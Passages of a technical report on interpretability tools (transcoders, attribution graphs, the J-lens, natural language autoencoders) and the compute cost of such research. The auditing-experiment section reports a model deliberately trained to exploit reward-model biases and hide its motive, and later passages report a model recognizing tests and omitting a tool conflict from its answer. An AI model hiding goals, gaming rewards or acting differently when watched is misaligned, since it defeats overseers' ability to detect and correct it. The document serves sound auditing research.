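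Researchers could extend the graphs by attributing each attention score to pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so this takes a lot of computation. Hanna and colleagues point to later Anthropic work that has begun to include attention. Until Hanna and colleagues' own tools support it, researchers can patch individual attention heads to find which ones matter.

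Error nodes are a problem mostly on unusual text. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled capital and lower-case letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety research, because attackers often write unusual prompts on purpose. Adding features reduces the error, but even the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

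The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, researchers need to know why those features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

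Even a pruned graph takes considerable time and effort to read, and it is easy to misread. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, while another works out that 6 and 9 give a final digit of 5. The task is so simple that they could check every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, whereas nobody can check a feature for refusals as thoroughly. The check showed that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on ordinary text examples. For instance, they had taken a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be one for any sum ending in 5.

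Each graph also covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Someone who found a "say *during*" feature on one prompt might therefore wrongly conclude that the model always uses it to produce that word. Hanna and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how to combine graphs for separate prompts into an account of how a model does a task.

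### Deep circuits that look shallow

CLTs produce short paths partly because they merge repeated steps. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, Ameisen and colleagues used per-layer transcoders and found a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaced them with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but the model may actually perform some of the merged steps. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph left out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that, if the model works this way, the CLT graph is unfaithful.

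*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can miss a step in a model's computation. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand, so they knew its steps. For each of two pairs of inputs, the first layer checks whether exactly one input is true. The second layer checks whether both pairs passed. A CLT trained on this network reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever activated. Its first-layer features predicted the final answer directly from the inputs, so the graph showed one step where the network takes two.

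A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reduce its training penalty on active features by having an early feature predict the result of a later step. A feature that writes to two layers adds little more to the penalty than a feature that writes to one, while two separate features add about twice as much.

This is harder to do in a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the model's steps to compare with. The small network also has only 16 possible inputs, few enough for a handful of features to act as a lookup table. The evidence from real models is preliminary. When Gemma-2 2B continued a well-known software licence with the word "sell", a graph from per-layer transcoders included general features for lists of verbs, which also responded to other texts. The CLT graph suggested that the model had memorized the licence. The researchers could change the form of the predicted verb by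 steering the general features, which supports the per-layer account. However, they acknowledge that the CLT could be right here.

The result matters most when researchers want to know whether a model takes an intermediate step at all. A CLT graph that lacks the step is weak evidence that the model skips it. Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B have public transcoders of both kinds, so researchers can trace the same prompt with each using very little compute. If the graphs differ, researchers can change the features in question in the original model and see whether its answer changes.

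## Turning features and activations into descriptions in words

People can't interpret an attribution graph until its features have labels. A person can label the few dozen features in a pruned graph, but a dictionary may contain millions. Anthropic reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many of them reflect only syntax or word choice. Researchers therefore have language models write most of the labels. They can also translate an activation directly into words, without using features, through a lens or a language model trained for the purpose.

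### Labelling a feature automatically

Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and save the passages where the feature activates most strongly, with the activating tokens marked. They then send perhaps 20 of these passages to a language model and ask it to label what the passages have in common. Neuronpedia shows two labels for one feature in Gemma-2 27B: "Jab and related sequences" from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and "names or words beginning with 'Jab' or similar syllables" from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

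To score a label, researchers collect new passages, say 10 that activate the feature and 10 that don't. They give a judge model only the label and the passages, and it predicts which ones activate the feature. If it picks 9 of the 10 activating passages and 2 of the others, it classifies 17 of the 20 correctly, or 85%, where guessing would give 50%. In a more demanding test, the judge predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and researchers compare its predictions with the real values.

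A label can score 85% and still be much too broad. Suppose the feature activates on one passage in 10,000. Among a million passages, the judge would pick 90 of the 100 that activate the feature and about 200,000 that don't. Researchers can find where a label is too broad by including near misses in the test, such as passages with "job" or "jar" for the "Jab" feature.

Labelling rare features also takes a lot of text. For one feature in a Qwen3-4B transcoder, labelled "ju", Neuronpedia displays examples from 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens. A feature that activates once in a million tokens would appear there about twice, too rarely to write a reliable label and test it. Some published labels have no score. For example, Neuronpedia lists the label "bibliography entries" for a Qwen3-1.7B feature without a score or the name of the model that wrote it.

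### The bill for a million features

Companies usually charge for access to their models by the token, and charge more for output tokens than input tokens. A prompt to label one feature, with 20 passages of 64 tokens and 200 tokens of instructions, has about 1,500 input tokens. Scoring the label on 20 new passages takes about 1,500 more. Each feature therefore needs about 3,000 input tokens and perhaps 100 output tokens, so a million features need about 3 billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens.

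The table applies three illustrative prices to these counts. It also covers the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, counted once for positive and once for negative activations, and a dictionary of 131,072 features for each of the model's layers.

| Price per million tokens, input / output | 1 million features | 917,000 neuron poles | 4.2 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 / $0.40 | $340 | $310 | $1,400 |
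| $1 / $5 | $3,500 | $3,200 | $14,700 |
| $5 / $25 | $17,500 | $16,000 | $73,500 |

Training that set of dictionaries on a billion tokens costs about $390 at the GPU price assumed earlier, so even the cheapest labels would cost more than three times as much as the dictionaries. If the labeller and the judge each write 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, the middle price for a million features rises from $3,500 to $13,500.

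Researchers can also use an open-weight model to write and judge the labels. A model with 8 billion parameters would take about 34 GPU-hours, or $86, to process the 3.1 billion tokens at the speed assumed earlier. However, generating text is slower than reading it, and a small model may write worse labels. For a study of a few graphs, it makes more sense to label only the features that remain after pruning. Labelling 55 features costs about 19 cents at the middle price.

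### Sort tests and the full range of activations

A sort test checks whether a feature's examples belong together without anyone describing them. The judge sees example passages for two or more features, then a new passage, and must say which feature the new passage activates. The score depends on which features researchers compare, because it is easier to distinguish French text from computer code than one kind of legal text from another.

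The choice of passages also affects the results. In sort tests by Shabalin and Piotrowski, neurons matched transcoder features only when the passages came from the strongest activations.

A simple case shows why the strongest examples look cleaner. Suppose a neuron responds to three concepts with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.4, and only one concept is present at a time, with a strength between 0 and 10. Every activation above 5 comes from the concept with weight 1, so the top 20 passages all share one meaning. If the other two concepts are ten times as common, most of the weaker activations come from them, and a label based on the top 20 is wrong about most passages that activate the neuron.

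Labels should therefore be based on examples from several ranges of activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's broader activations form several coherent groups, so one neuron may need several labels. The choice of examples has also influenced the field. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that researchers moved from neurons to learned dictionaries largely because dictionary features scored better in automated tests.

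### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A lens translates an activation into words without a dictionary of features or labels. The simplest is the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had no more layers. This works fairly well in late layers, where the stream is already close to its final form, but often produces meaningless fragments in earlier ones.

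Suppose layer 20 represents "spider" as the vector (1, 0), and later layers turn it into (0, 1), which the unembedding matrix maps to "spider". The logit lens applies the same matrix directly to the layer 20 vector, (1, 0), and returns "the". To get the right word, researchers need to know how later layers change the vector.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate this change with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input number on each output number. They compute it from the stream at layer *l* and position *t* to the final stream at the same position and every later one, then average over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

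$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\right)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before multiplying by that matrix. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers read the few tokens with the highest scores.

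The averaging matters because an activation can affect the output in a way specific to one prompt. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* gives the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Here a representation of "spider" makes the model more likely to write "eight". In other texts it may lead to words about webs or fear. The average keeps the effect these cases share, which is that the model becomes more likely to write "spider" at some point.

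In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it gave the rest of "crookedly", which Sonnet wrote next.

### Whether the words are ones the model uses

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens's words by changing the activations. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens just before it answered. They then replaced the part of the activation along the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount along the "Rugby" direction, and Sonnet named rugby.

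They also split the model's vectors for various concepts into a part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the typical vector's variance. Swapping this part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. This is good evidence that the lens finds what the model can report, but the lens leaves most of the activation uninterpreted.

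A forum post titled *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the logit lens did better than the J-lens at every layer tested. One test measured how well each lens predicts the next token. This is weak evidence against the method, because the J-lens is meant to show intermediate steps rather than the output, and Gurnee and colleagues also found it worst at this task. However, the post reports that the J-lens also did worse on a task where it should have done better. The J-lens may work less well in small models, a question Gurnee and colleagues leave open.

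The J-lens can only return single tokens, so it may miss a concept that takes several words to name. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and a model can carry out well-practised steps that don't appear in the lens's output. Researchers therefore can't rule out deception just because "deceive" isn't among the top words.

### What the backward passes cost

Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in the final stream. Each pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer, so researchers can fit all layers together. Only activation gradients are needed, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which gives

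$$\text{FLOP} \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{width} \times \text{prompts} \times \text{tokens per prompt}$$

| Prompts of 128 tokens | 8 billion parameters, width 4,096 | 70 billion parameters, width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 minutes | 1 GPU-hour |
| 100 | 35 minutes | 10 GPU-hours |
| 1,000 | 5.8 GPU-hours, $15 | 102 GPU-hours, $255 |

Ten prompts may be enough for a first look, since the J-lens for Sonnet 4.5 already beat the logit lens with ten and improved only modestly with more. Real runs can be far slower than the table suggests. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a forum post, reports that 1,000 prompts took about 6.7 hours on GPT-2 medium, which has only 355 million parameters, using a small L4 GPU at 12% of its maximum speed. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents a lens fitted on 250 prompts for a mixture-of-experts model with about 950 billion parameters.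 Many researchers won't need to fit a lens, because the *Jacobian Lens* collection on Hugging Face offers ready-made ones to download.

Reading the lens takes little computation if researchers choose the words in advance. For an 8-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, scoring every word at one layer adds about 7% to a forward pass. Scoring 1,000 chosen words adds about 0.05%.

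### The J++ lens

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described the J++ lens, an improved version of the J-lens. The J-lens gives every position equal weight, so positions with very noisy gradients distort the average. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor words.

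The J++ lens also borrows a change to the backward pass from the *R-lens*, which gives clearer words in early layers. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a set of released lenses, the R-lens treats some factors, such as the scale used in normalization, as constants when computing gradients. This doesn't change the model's outputs. Finally, the J++ lens filters out words that appear for no good reason.

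The finished lens is still one matrix per layer, so reading it takes no more computation than reading the original. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but they describe the work as preliminary.

### Natural language autoencoders

A lens returns a list of single words, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a few short paragraphs about an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make one from two modified copies of the model they want to study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The loss is the squared difference between the original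 activation *h* and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor and *z* is the description. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its output is text, which gradients can't pass through. For the open-weight models, the program samples several descriptions of the same activation and makes the verbalizer more likely to write those with the smallest error.

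This loss does not require readable English. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text while the error fell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far during reinforcement learning. To check whether the finished descriptions contained a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

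The reconstructions explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the variance explained from 38% to 71% in a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. That is 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,440 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, excluding the earlier training on summaries. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing one token's activation takes hundreds of times as much computation as producing that activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

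### The auditing experiment

Anthropic tested whether NLAs help find a model's hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models (the models that score answers during training). They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its reason. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could question the Haiku model and use various tools. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the Haiku model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models.

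Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with NLAs succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoder features showed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

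The NLA's own training text didn't include the invented study, but both its halves started as copies of the altered model, so they contained some knowledge of the study. The results also depended on the layer. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model's layers mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Agents with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time, and they didn't find significantly more of the odd habits. When agents could search only the documents from the earliest stage of training, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and NLAs gave no benefit.

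### How a fluent description can be wrong

The verbalizer is a language model, so it can add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. When Claude Opus 4.6 processed a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, the NLA's description falsely stated that the passage named a particular historical source. Training may barely penalize a mistake like this, because the reconstructor can produce nearly the same activation from the wrong source as from the right one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the verbalizer's writing got worse.

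Claims about the text are easy to check by reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about its general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, the reconstruction was worse after deleting a true claim from a description than after deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

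None of this shows whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true. One way to test such a claim is to edit it and see whether the model's output changes. When Opus 4.6 began a rhyme, the description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edited text contained "mouse", so the vector might simply have promoted that word. In another experiment, they changed only "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model more often gave the odd number the user had asked for.

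Researchers can also change the situation and check whether the descriptions change to match. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs that Opus 4.6 recognized a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered such figures or left them unchanged. The percentages are less informative than the differences between them, because a transcript counted if any one of 50 descriptions mentioned a test. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count.

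A label based only on the texts that activate a feature may miss what the feature does to the output. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) extends the logit lens to describe both the inputs that activate a feature and the words it promotes, including its effects through later layers. If a feature activates on the names of cities but promotes the names of countries, "cities" is an incomplete label, and setting the feature to zero should make country names less likely.

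Researchers can check a whole NLA explanation against the results of a different method. In one test, they rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanation suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the question.

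## Estimating a project's GPU-hours and its cost

A single probe, graph or dictionary can cost a few dollars or less, but a published study may need hundreds of runs because researchers try different settings, retrain from new random starting weights and repeat failed runs. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski itemised the computing behind their comparison of transcoders with neurons. They list each run's settings and hours, so anyone planning a similar study can estimate the hours from the settings and check the estimate against the actual figure.

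### From a list of runs to GPU-hours

A budget starts with a list of every kind of run the study needs, such as recording activations, training dictionaries or making graphs. For each kind, researchers write down the model, the number of tokens and the number of forward and backward passes, and work out the FLOP for one run. They then calculate

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{F}{3600 \times R \times u} \times \text{settings} \times \text{seeds} \times m$$

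*F* is the FLOP for one run, *R* is the GPU's peak speed in FLOP per second, and *u* is the utilisation, the share of that peak the program reaches. A seed is the number that determines the random starting weights. The multiplier *m* allows for failed runs and unplanned experiments. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both peak at about 990 trillion FLOP per second with 2-byte numbers, so the 400 trillion assumed earlier is a utilisation of about 40%.

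In a typical run, Shabalin and Piotrowski train a transcoder with 262,144 features on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The run has 15,000 training steps, each using 256 texts of 128 tokens, for a total of 492 million tokens. Running the model as far as that layer takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The transcoder has 1.34 billion parameters, so training it at 6 FLOP per parameter per token takes another 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run should take 4.6 hours.

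It actually takes about three hours, probably because the software skips the features TopK has set to zero, which leaves little more than the encoder's forward pass, or 0.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The corrected estimate is 2.3 hours, which is close enough for a budget. The actual time implies a utilisation of about 31%.

The same formula greatly underestimates the time needed for some other work. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran 10 million tokens through the model for each transcoder to find example texts for its features. On Gemma 3 4B, one such pass should take just over three minutes, so even a hundred would take under six hours, but they report about 40 hours. Much of that time probably went into sorting and saving examples for hundreds of thousands of features, which uses almost no FLOP.

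Timing a short version of each kind of run is therefore safer than applying one utilisation figure to all of them. One per cent of a three-hour training run takes less than two minutes. Researchers should exclude the time spent loading the model, or they will multiply it by a hundred when they scale up the result.

### How repetition multiplies the total

The table lists all the GPU time that Shabalin and Piotrowski report. They used a private cluster, so the prices are what the same hours would cost at $5.40 per H200 per hour, one provider's rental rate in October 2026.

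| Work | H200-hours | Price at $5.40 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK transcoders on one layer, including sweeps | 300 | $1,620 |
| Five sets of transcoders for all 34 layers | 140 | $760 |
| JumpReLU training code, including sweeps | 225–350 | $1,220–1,890 |
| Recording activations for probes | 75 | $410 |
| Tracing circuits | 65 | $350 |
| Collecting example texts for sort tests | 40 | $220 |
| Probes for two-word phrases | 30 | $160 |
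| Comparing responses to small changes in input | under 10 | $50 |
| Case study of distress in Gemma 3 27B | 9 | $50 |
| Activations for a study of line breaks | under 2 | $10 |
| **Total** | **896–1,021** | **$4,840–5,510** |

Training takes about three-quarters of the GPU-hours, and nearly all of that goes to repeated runs. One single-layer TopK run takes 3 GPU-hours, and one set for all the layers takes 28. By the formula, one JumpReLU run of the same width takes about 4. Doing each once would take 35 GPU-hours, or about 5% of the 665 to 790 used for training.

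Most of the repetition was needed to show that larger transcoders find few additional recurring features, which required several widths and two seeds for each. The researchers' main TopK grid has five widths, three sparsity settings and two seeds, for a total of 30 runs and about 90 hours. They report 300 hours of single-layer training in all. The grid for the second training code has 12 runs, which should take about 80 hours by the formula, but they report 225 to 350 hours.

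In both cases the total is roughly three to four times the estimate from the main grid alone. Some of the difference comes from failed runs, but the researchers also tried starting features at the neurons' directions, tying each feature to one neuron, and adding a new term to the loss, and they searched for learning rates by hand. Researchers without records of their own could reasonably set *m* to 3, and lower it if their plan already includes most of the variants.

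The itemised hours are also uncertain. Shabalin and Piotrowski say most of them are overestimates and may include inefficient runs or experiments left out of the paper. They also say the hours exclude exploratory runs with no reported results, so it isn't clear how much trial and error the figures cover. Their own total is 1,000 to 1,200 hours, somewhat more than the sum of the items.

### Processors, judges and disks

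Ordinary processors can also have a lot to do. For their probes, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 113 tasks at every layer, with six numbers of features. Each combination needs 11 fits to choose a penalty on large weights and one more on the full training set. For Gemma 3 4B that makes

$$113 \times 34 \times 6 \times 12 \approx 277{,}000 \text{ fits}$$

and the same again for the transcoder they were comparing with the neurons. If each fit takes two seconds, the two sets need about 300 CPU-hours for this one model. Across all their models, the researchers used several thousand. At $0.015 for a processor core and $0.0045 for each gigabyte of memory per hour, which Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives as the October rates of the cloud company Nebius, 5,000 CPU-hours with 4 GB each cost $165.

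The study also used 73,000 to 103,000 calls to Claude models to judge whether a feature's examples belong together. A call in the main sort test includes 21 excerpts of up to 40 tokens. With 200 tokens of instructions, each call would have about 1,040 input tokens, for a total of 76 to 107 million. These would cost between $76 and $540 at the illustrative prices of $1 and $5 per million input tokens used earlier. If the judge also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, the output would add $365 to $515 even at the cheaper rate of $5 per million output tokens.

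The number of calls multiplies in the same way as the number of training runs. Each configuration needs 500 trials, so the 50,000 to 80,000 calls for the main sort test cover only 100 to 160 configurations. Researchers who run the judge themselves have to include it in the GPU budget instead. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used Llama 3.3 70B, which needs two H200s, to label the steps of maths problems as right or wrong. They then checked many of the labels by hand, which also takes paid time.

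Storage is cheap if researchers keep only what they have trained. At 4 bytes per number, 170 transcoders of the standard size take up 0.9 TB, which costs $18 a month at the $20 per terabyte assumed earlier. Saving the activations used to train them costs much more, because they take up 5 TB for one layer and 171 TB for all 34. Storing all 171 TB would cost $3,400 a month, more than half the cost of all the GPU time.

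Many cloud companies also charge for data that leaves their network. At an illustrative $90 per terabyte, moving the 171 TB to another company would cost about $15,000. That fee may cancel out the savings from renting cheaper GPUs elsewhere. Cloud companies usually keep charging for disks after the GPUs are switched off, so the budget should include a date for deleting them.

### What a GPU-hour costs in late 2026

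Rental prices vary so much that a budget needs a date and a named source for each rate. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the H100 at $2.95 an hour and the H200 at $6.88 on 28 November 2026, but doesn't name the index these figures come from. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the H100 at $4.50 an hour and the H200 at $5.40, effective 1 October.

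Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents H200s in servers of eight. Its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists reserved time at $5.97 or $6.87 per GPU an hour, depending on the type of server. Vantage's *p5en.48xlarge* lists the second type at $63.30 an hour for the whole server on demand, or $24.90 if AWS may take it back. The next table applies these rates to the 896 to 1,021 hours in the study.

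| Kind of rental | Price per GPU-hour | Price of the study |
|---|---|---|
| H200, market price on 28 November | $6.88 | $6,200–7,000 |
| H200, single GPU on demand | $5.40 | $4,800–5,500 |
| H200, reserved server of eight | $5.97 | $5,300–6,100 |
| H200, server of eight on demand | $7.91 | $7,100–8,100 |
| H200, interruptible server of eight | $3.11 | $2,800–3,200 |
| H100, single GPU on demand | $4.50 | $4,000–4,600 |
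| H100, market price on 28 November | $2.95 | $2,600–3,000 |

The rows for eight-GPU servers assume that all eight GPUs are busy. The $2.50 per GPU-hour used in earlier calculations is now a little low for an H100 and less than half the price of an H200. The two chips have the same peak speed, but the H100 moves data more slowly and has 80 GB of memory, compared with 141 GB on the H200. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a transcoder with 262,144 features takes about 21 GB, which fits easily on either chip. Training one with a million features takes 86 GB, which is too much for a single H100. Paying for the H200 makes sense only for runs that need the memory, although jobs limited by data movement will take longer on an H100.

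Advertised GPU prices can be higher than what customers pay. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. Large customers can probably negotiate more easily than a small research group, so the advertised rate is safer to use in a budget.

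### On-demand, reserved and interruptible rental

On-demand rental suits research best because users can start and stop at any time, but GPUs are not always available. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that on-demand capacity had sold out in the spring of 2026. InfoQ (2026) quotes an AWS user who says that the largest servers can rarely be started on demand, so the reserved price is in effect the one users pay.

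AWS sells short reservations called Capacity Blocks. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* explains that customers can book them up to eight weeks ahead, for one day to several weeks, and pay upfront. A five-day block of eight H200s provides 960 GPU-hours, close to what the whole transcoder study used, for about $5,700. But to use all those hours, researchers would have to keep all eight GPUs busy day and night, which is difficult because they usually need to look at one result before choosing the next experiment.

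If they keep the server for 30 days instead and still use only 960 GPU-hours, they pay about $34,400, or $36 per GPU-hour used rather than $5.97. Idle time can easily add more to the cost than the choice of provider. It makes sense to develop the code on one small GPU rented by the hour, and to reserve a server only once there is a queue of jobs ready to run.

Longer commitments bring larger discounts. Holori's *p5en.48xlarge* listed savings of 21% to 37% in February 2026 for customers who committed to a year. At the larger discount, a year of one eight-GPU server cost about $349,000. A one-year commitment only makes sense for an organisation with many projects, since the transcoder study would use less than 1.5% of the hours.

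Interruptible rental, also called spot or preemptible, is cheap because the provider can take the machine back. AWS's interruptible price is 61% below its on-demand price for the same server. Nebius advertises interruptible H100s and H200s from $0.79 an hour, but the price can change with demand as often as every 15 minutes.

Interruptions matter less for short jobs. If the provider takes the machine back once every 12 hours on average, a three-hour run that restarts from the beginning after each interruption will take about 3.4 hours of GPU time, or 14% more, but the discount saves far more than that adds. For runs lasting days, researchers need to save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state from which a run can resume. A web service that other people depend on shouldn't use interruptible machines.

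The cost of a run can also depend on the smallest number of GPUs a company will rent out. Most of the runs in the transcoder study need one GPU. A three-hour run costs $190 on an AWS server rented on demand if the other seven GPUs sit idle, compared with $16 on one H200 at Nebius. CoreWeave, another GPU rental company, also prices H100s in servers of eight, which cost $49.24 an hour in August according to Spheron, a competitor. Researchers with many small runs can do eight at once on a server, but they have to write the code that assigns jobs to GPUs, and they pay for the whole server until the slowest job finishes.

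### How prices moved in 2025 and 2026

GPU rental got cheaper in the first half of 2025. In June, AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced cuts of up to 45% for its H100 servers and up to 26% for one type of H200 server. Demand for both chips held firm in late 2025, partly because more people were running open-weight models. SemiAnalysis recalls that most people in the industry had expected both chips to get much cheaper as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived.

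The price of a one-year H100 contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. By contrast, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), using data from the price tracker Ornn, reports that hourly prices for short-term H100 rental fell about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, and that the market began to recover in April and May. Customers may have been paying more for guaranteed supply while short-term capacity was still easy to find.

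H200 prices rose the most. Tunguz, an investor who also uses Ornn's data, gives prices for the newer B200 and the price gap between it and the previous generation. These figures put the H200 at about $2.03 in early March and $3.15 six weeks later. By late October, the H200 had risen 160% since January and the H100 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The $6.88 reported in November is more than three times the March price, although the two figures may come from different indexes.

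Individual providers have raised their list prices by smaller but still large amounts. Nebius charged $3.50 an hour for an H200 from October 2025 and now charges $5.40, 54% more. AWS raised the reserved price of its cheaper H200 server from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in January 2026. According to Spheron's *AWS Capacity Blocks Pricing 2026*, a second increase of about 20% in July brought the price to $47.76.

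A thousand H200-hours would therefore have cost about $2,000 at the market price in March and $6,900 in November. Researchers who estimate a study months before they run it should state the GPU-hours separately from the price, because the GPU-hours depend only on the work and remain useful when the dollar figure is out of date. They should also work out what they would drop if the price doubled.

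### From a dollar to a laboratory's budget

Researchers can see whether a change to the training method looks promising from a very small run. For example, they could train six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 features and a different sparsity setting, on the same 200 million tokens. If the SAEs read a layer halfway through the model, the formula gives 0.65 GPU-hours, including the time to produce the activations. That costs about $1 at $1.50 per GPU-hour, or $1.90 at November's H100 price.

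At the other extreme is a suite that covers a whole model, as Gemma Scope 2 does for Gemma 3 27B. A laboratory might train dictionaries of 262,144 features at three places in every layer, plus a transcoder for every layer, each at two sparsity settings. Training these eight sets on eight billion tokens would take an estimated 47,000 GPU-hours, at the rate calculated earlier of 728 GPU-hours per billion tokens for one dictionary per layer. Google's own figure may be quite different, since it uses its own chips and chose different widths for different parts of the model.

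The table compares the three with the computing needed to train the models they study. Google trained Gemma 2 2B on about 2 trillion tokens, Gemma 3 4B on 4 trillion and Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion. The training hours are based on the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token and the same GPU speed.

| | Six small SAEs | The transcoder study | A laboratory suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B | Mainly Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
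| GPU-hours | 0.65 | 896–1,021 | 47,000 |
| Price at $5.40 per hour | $3.50 | $4,800–5,500 | $250,000 |
| GPU-hours to train the model | 17,000 | 67,000 | 1.6 million |
| Study as a share of training | 0.004% | 1.3–1.5% | 3% |

The suite has about 1.4 trillion parameters, 52 times as many as the model. It still takes far less computing to train, because its dictionaries train on 1,750 times fewer tokens. At $5.40 an hour, training the model would cost about $8.5 million. That covers only the main training run, not the failed attempts and smaller experiments that preceded it.

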